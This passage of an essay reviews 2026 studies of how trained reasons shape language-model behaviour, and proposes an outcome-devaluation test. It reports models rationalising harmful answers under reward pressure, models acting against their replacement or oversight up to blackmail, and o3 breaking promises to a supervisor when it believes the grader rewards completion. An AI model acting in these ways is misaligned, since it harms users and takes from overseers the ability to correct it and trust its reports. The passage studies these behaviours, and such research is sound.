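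Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, also gave a model five rules and then rewarded it for breaking them. They used gpt-oss-20b, an openly available OpenAI model. One version gave no reason for the rules, another said the model should follow them because its constitution assigned them, and a third derived the other rules from one in favour of America. When asked to explain a choice, models trained on the second version cited the constitution, and those trained on the third cited America's interests.

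The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been rewritten as mathematics problems. Without training on the rules, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8 per cent of such requests at first and 82 per cent after 60 steps. Models trained on the rules had reached 60 per cent by then and caught up by 120 steps. The kind of reason they had learned made little difference.

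The rules did change the reasoning that came before the harmful answers. In 92 per cent of cases, the models that had learned the rules argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". In gpt-oss-20b the figure was 34 per cent.

None of the three versions gave the model Ruth's kind of reason. The third version's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Someone who avoids harm for that reason has no objection to harm the world never hears about. Khursheed and colleagues have shown that a reward can overcome bare rules, rules backed by authority and rules backed by national advantage. They have not tested whether a model would hold out longer if it had learned to refuse because people would get hurt.

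### Training on an ideal of virtue

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, wrote a constitution inspired by Aristotle that tells the model to pursue excellence with honesty, temperance and justice, and stresses autonomy and self-worth. They compared it with a general constitution about being helpful and harmless, and with one based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, which emphasises obedience and accepting one's function. For each constitution, a second model used it to criticise and rewrite draft answers, and the researchers fine-tuned on the rewritten answers.

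Some of these models were trained only on ordinary safety questions and general helpfulness. All three constitutions would have led to similar refusals, since each would tell a model not to help someone steal his grandfather's wallet. The models nevertheless differed on matters the questions had not raised. The researchers gave them 779 statements about wanting power, resources and freedom from supervision. The virtuous models endorsed the most statements that the researchers considered dangerous, and the obedient models endorsed the fewest. But the obedient models were the most willing to help with harmful requests, while the virtuous ones refused as reliably as those trained on the general constitution. The main results held for two larger models.

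Reasons that shaped the wording of a refusal therefore seem to have affected much of the models' other behaviour. This evidence is weaker than the cheese experiment's, because the training answers were not identical, and models trained on the obedient constitution's answers may simply have learned to go along with whoever was asking.

The paper's title also claims more than the tests can show. In one test, a model working for an organisation learned from staff emails that it would be replaced or that someone would have to approve its actions. The researchers counted anything it did against the decision, from asking for reconsideration to blackmail. Ruth might ask a manager to reconsider without being any less honest. Del Pinal and colleagues accept that people praise such traits in one another, but they worry about the same traits in a system far more powerful than we are. They also say their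 tests do not measure such a system's ultimate goals.

### What would devaluation look like?

Nobody appears to have run a strict outcome devaluation experiment on a language model. The closest experiment is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

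The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87 per cent of cases if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and in 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so in 40 and 24 per cent of cases, respectively.

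The late version is like Colin, whose honesty depends on the camera. By the psychologists' standard it is also highly goal-directed. More training made it more goal-directed, whereas long training made Adams's rats less sensitive to the value of their pellets. But the researchers changed which act would earn the reward and left its value unchanged, so this was not a test of devaluation.

A devaluation test could start from the cheese experiment:

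1. Train two copies to prefer cream cheese, one because it is affordable and the other because it is American, until they choose it equally often.
2. Train both on news reports that a shortage has made cream cheese much dearer than Brie. The reports should say nothing about what anyone ought to prefer.
3. Stop all training and ask both copies to choose a cheese.

The predictions carry over from the rat experiments. Only the copy that learned to care about price should switch to Brie. Reports that cream cheese now comes from abroad and Brie from Wisconsin should make only the other copy switch. If fine-tuning had merely attached a response to a question, both copies would keep choosing cream cheese in both cases. Stopping all training in the third step serves the same purpose as disconnecting the pellets, because it prevents the model from learning anything new during the test.

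The researchers would need to check that both copies had learned the news, and to repeat the test after different amounts of training on cheese. They would also need to establish that the value had influenced the model's choices in the first place, because otherwise its failure to switch cheeses would not be a sign of habit. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the outcomes that models prefer and what they do to bring them about. In its experiment, seven models wrote essays, translations and other pieces with different consequences attached to success.

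Even a switch to Brie would leave some doubt, because the model could associate Brie with cheapness and cheapness with preference. A harder test would set a reason against the words that usually accompany it. Suppose developers train a shop's chat assistant to refund customers who have paid too much, and give the reason that people should pay exactly what they owe. A customer then asks about a bill that is too low. The reason supports telling him that he owes more, although every training example ended with a customer getting money back.
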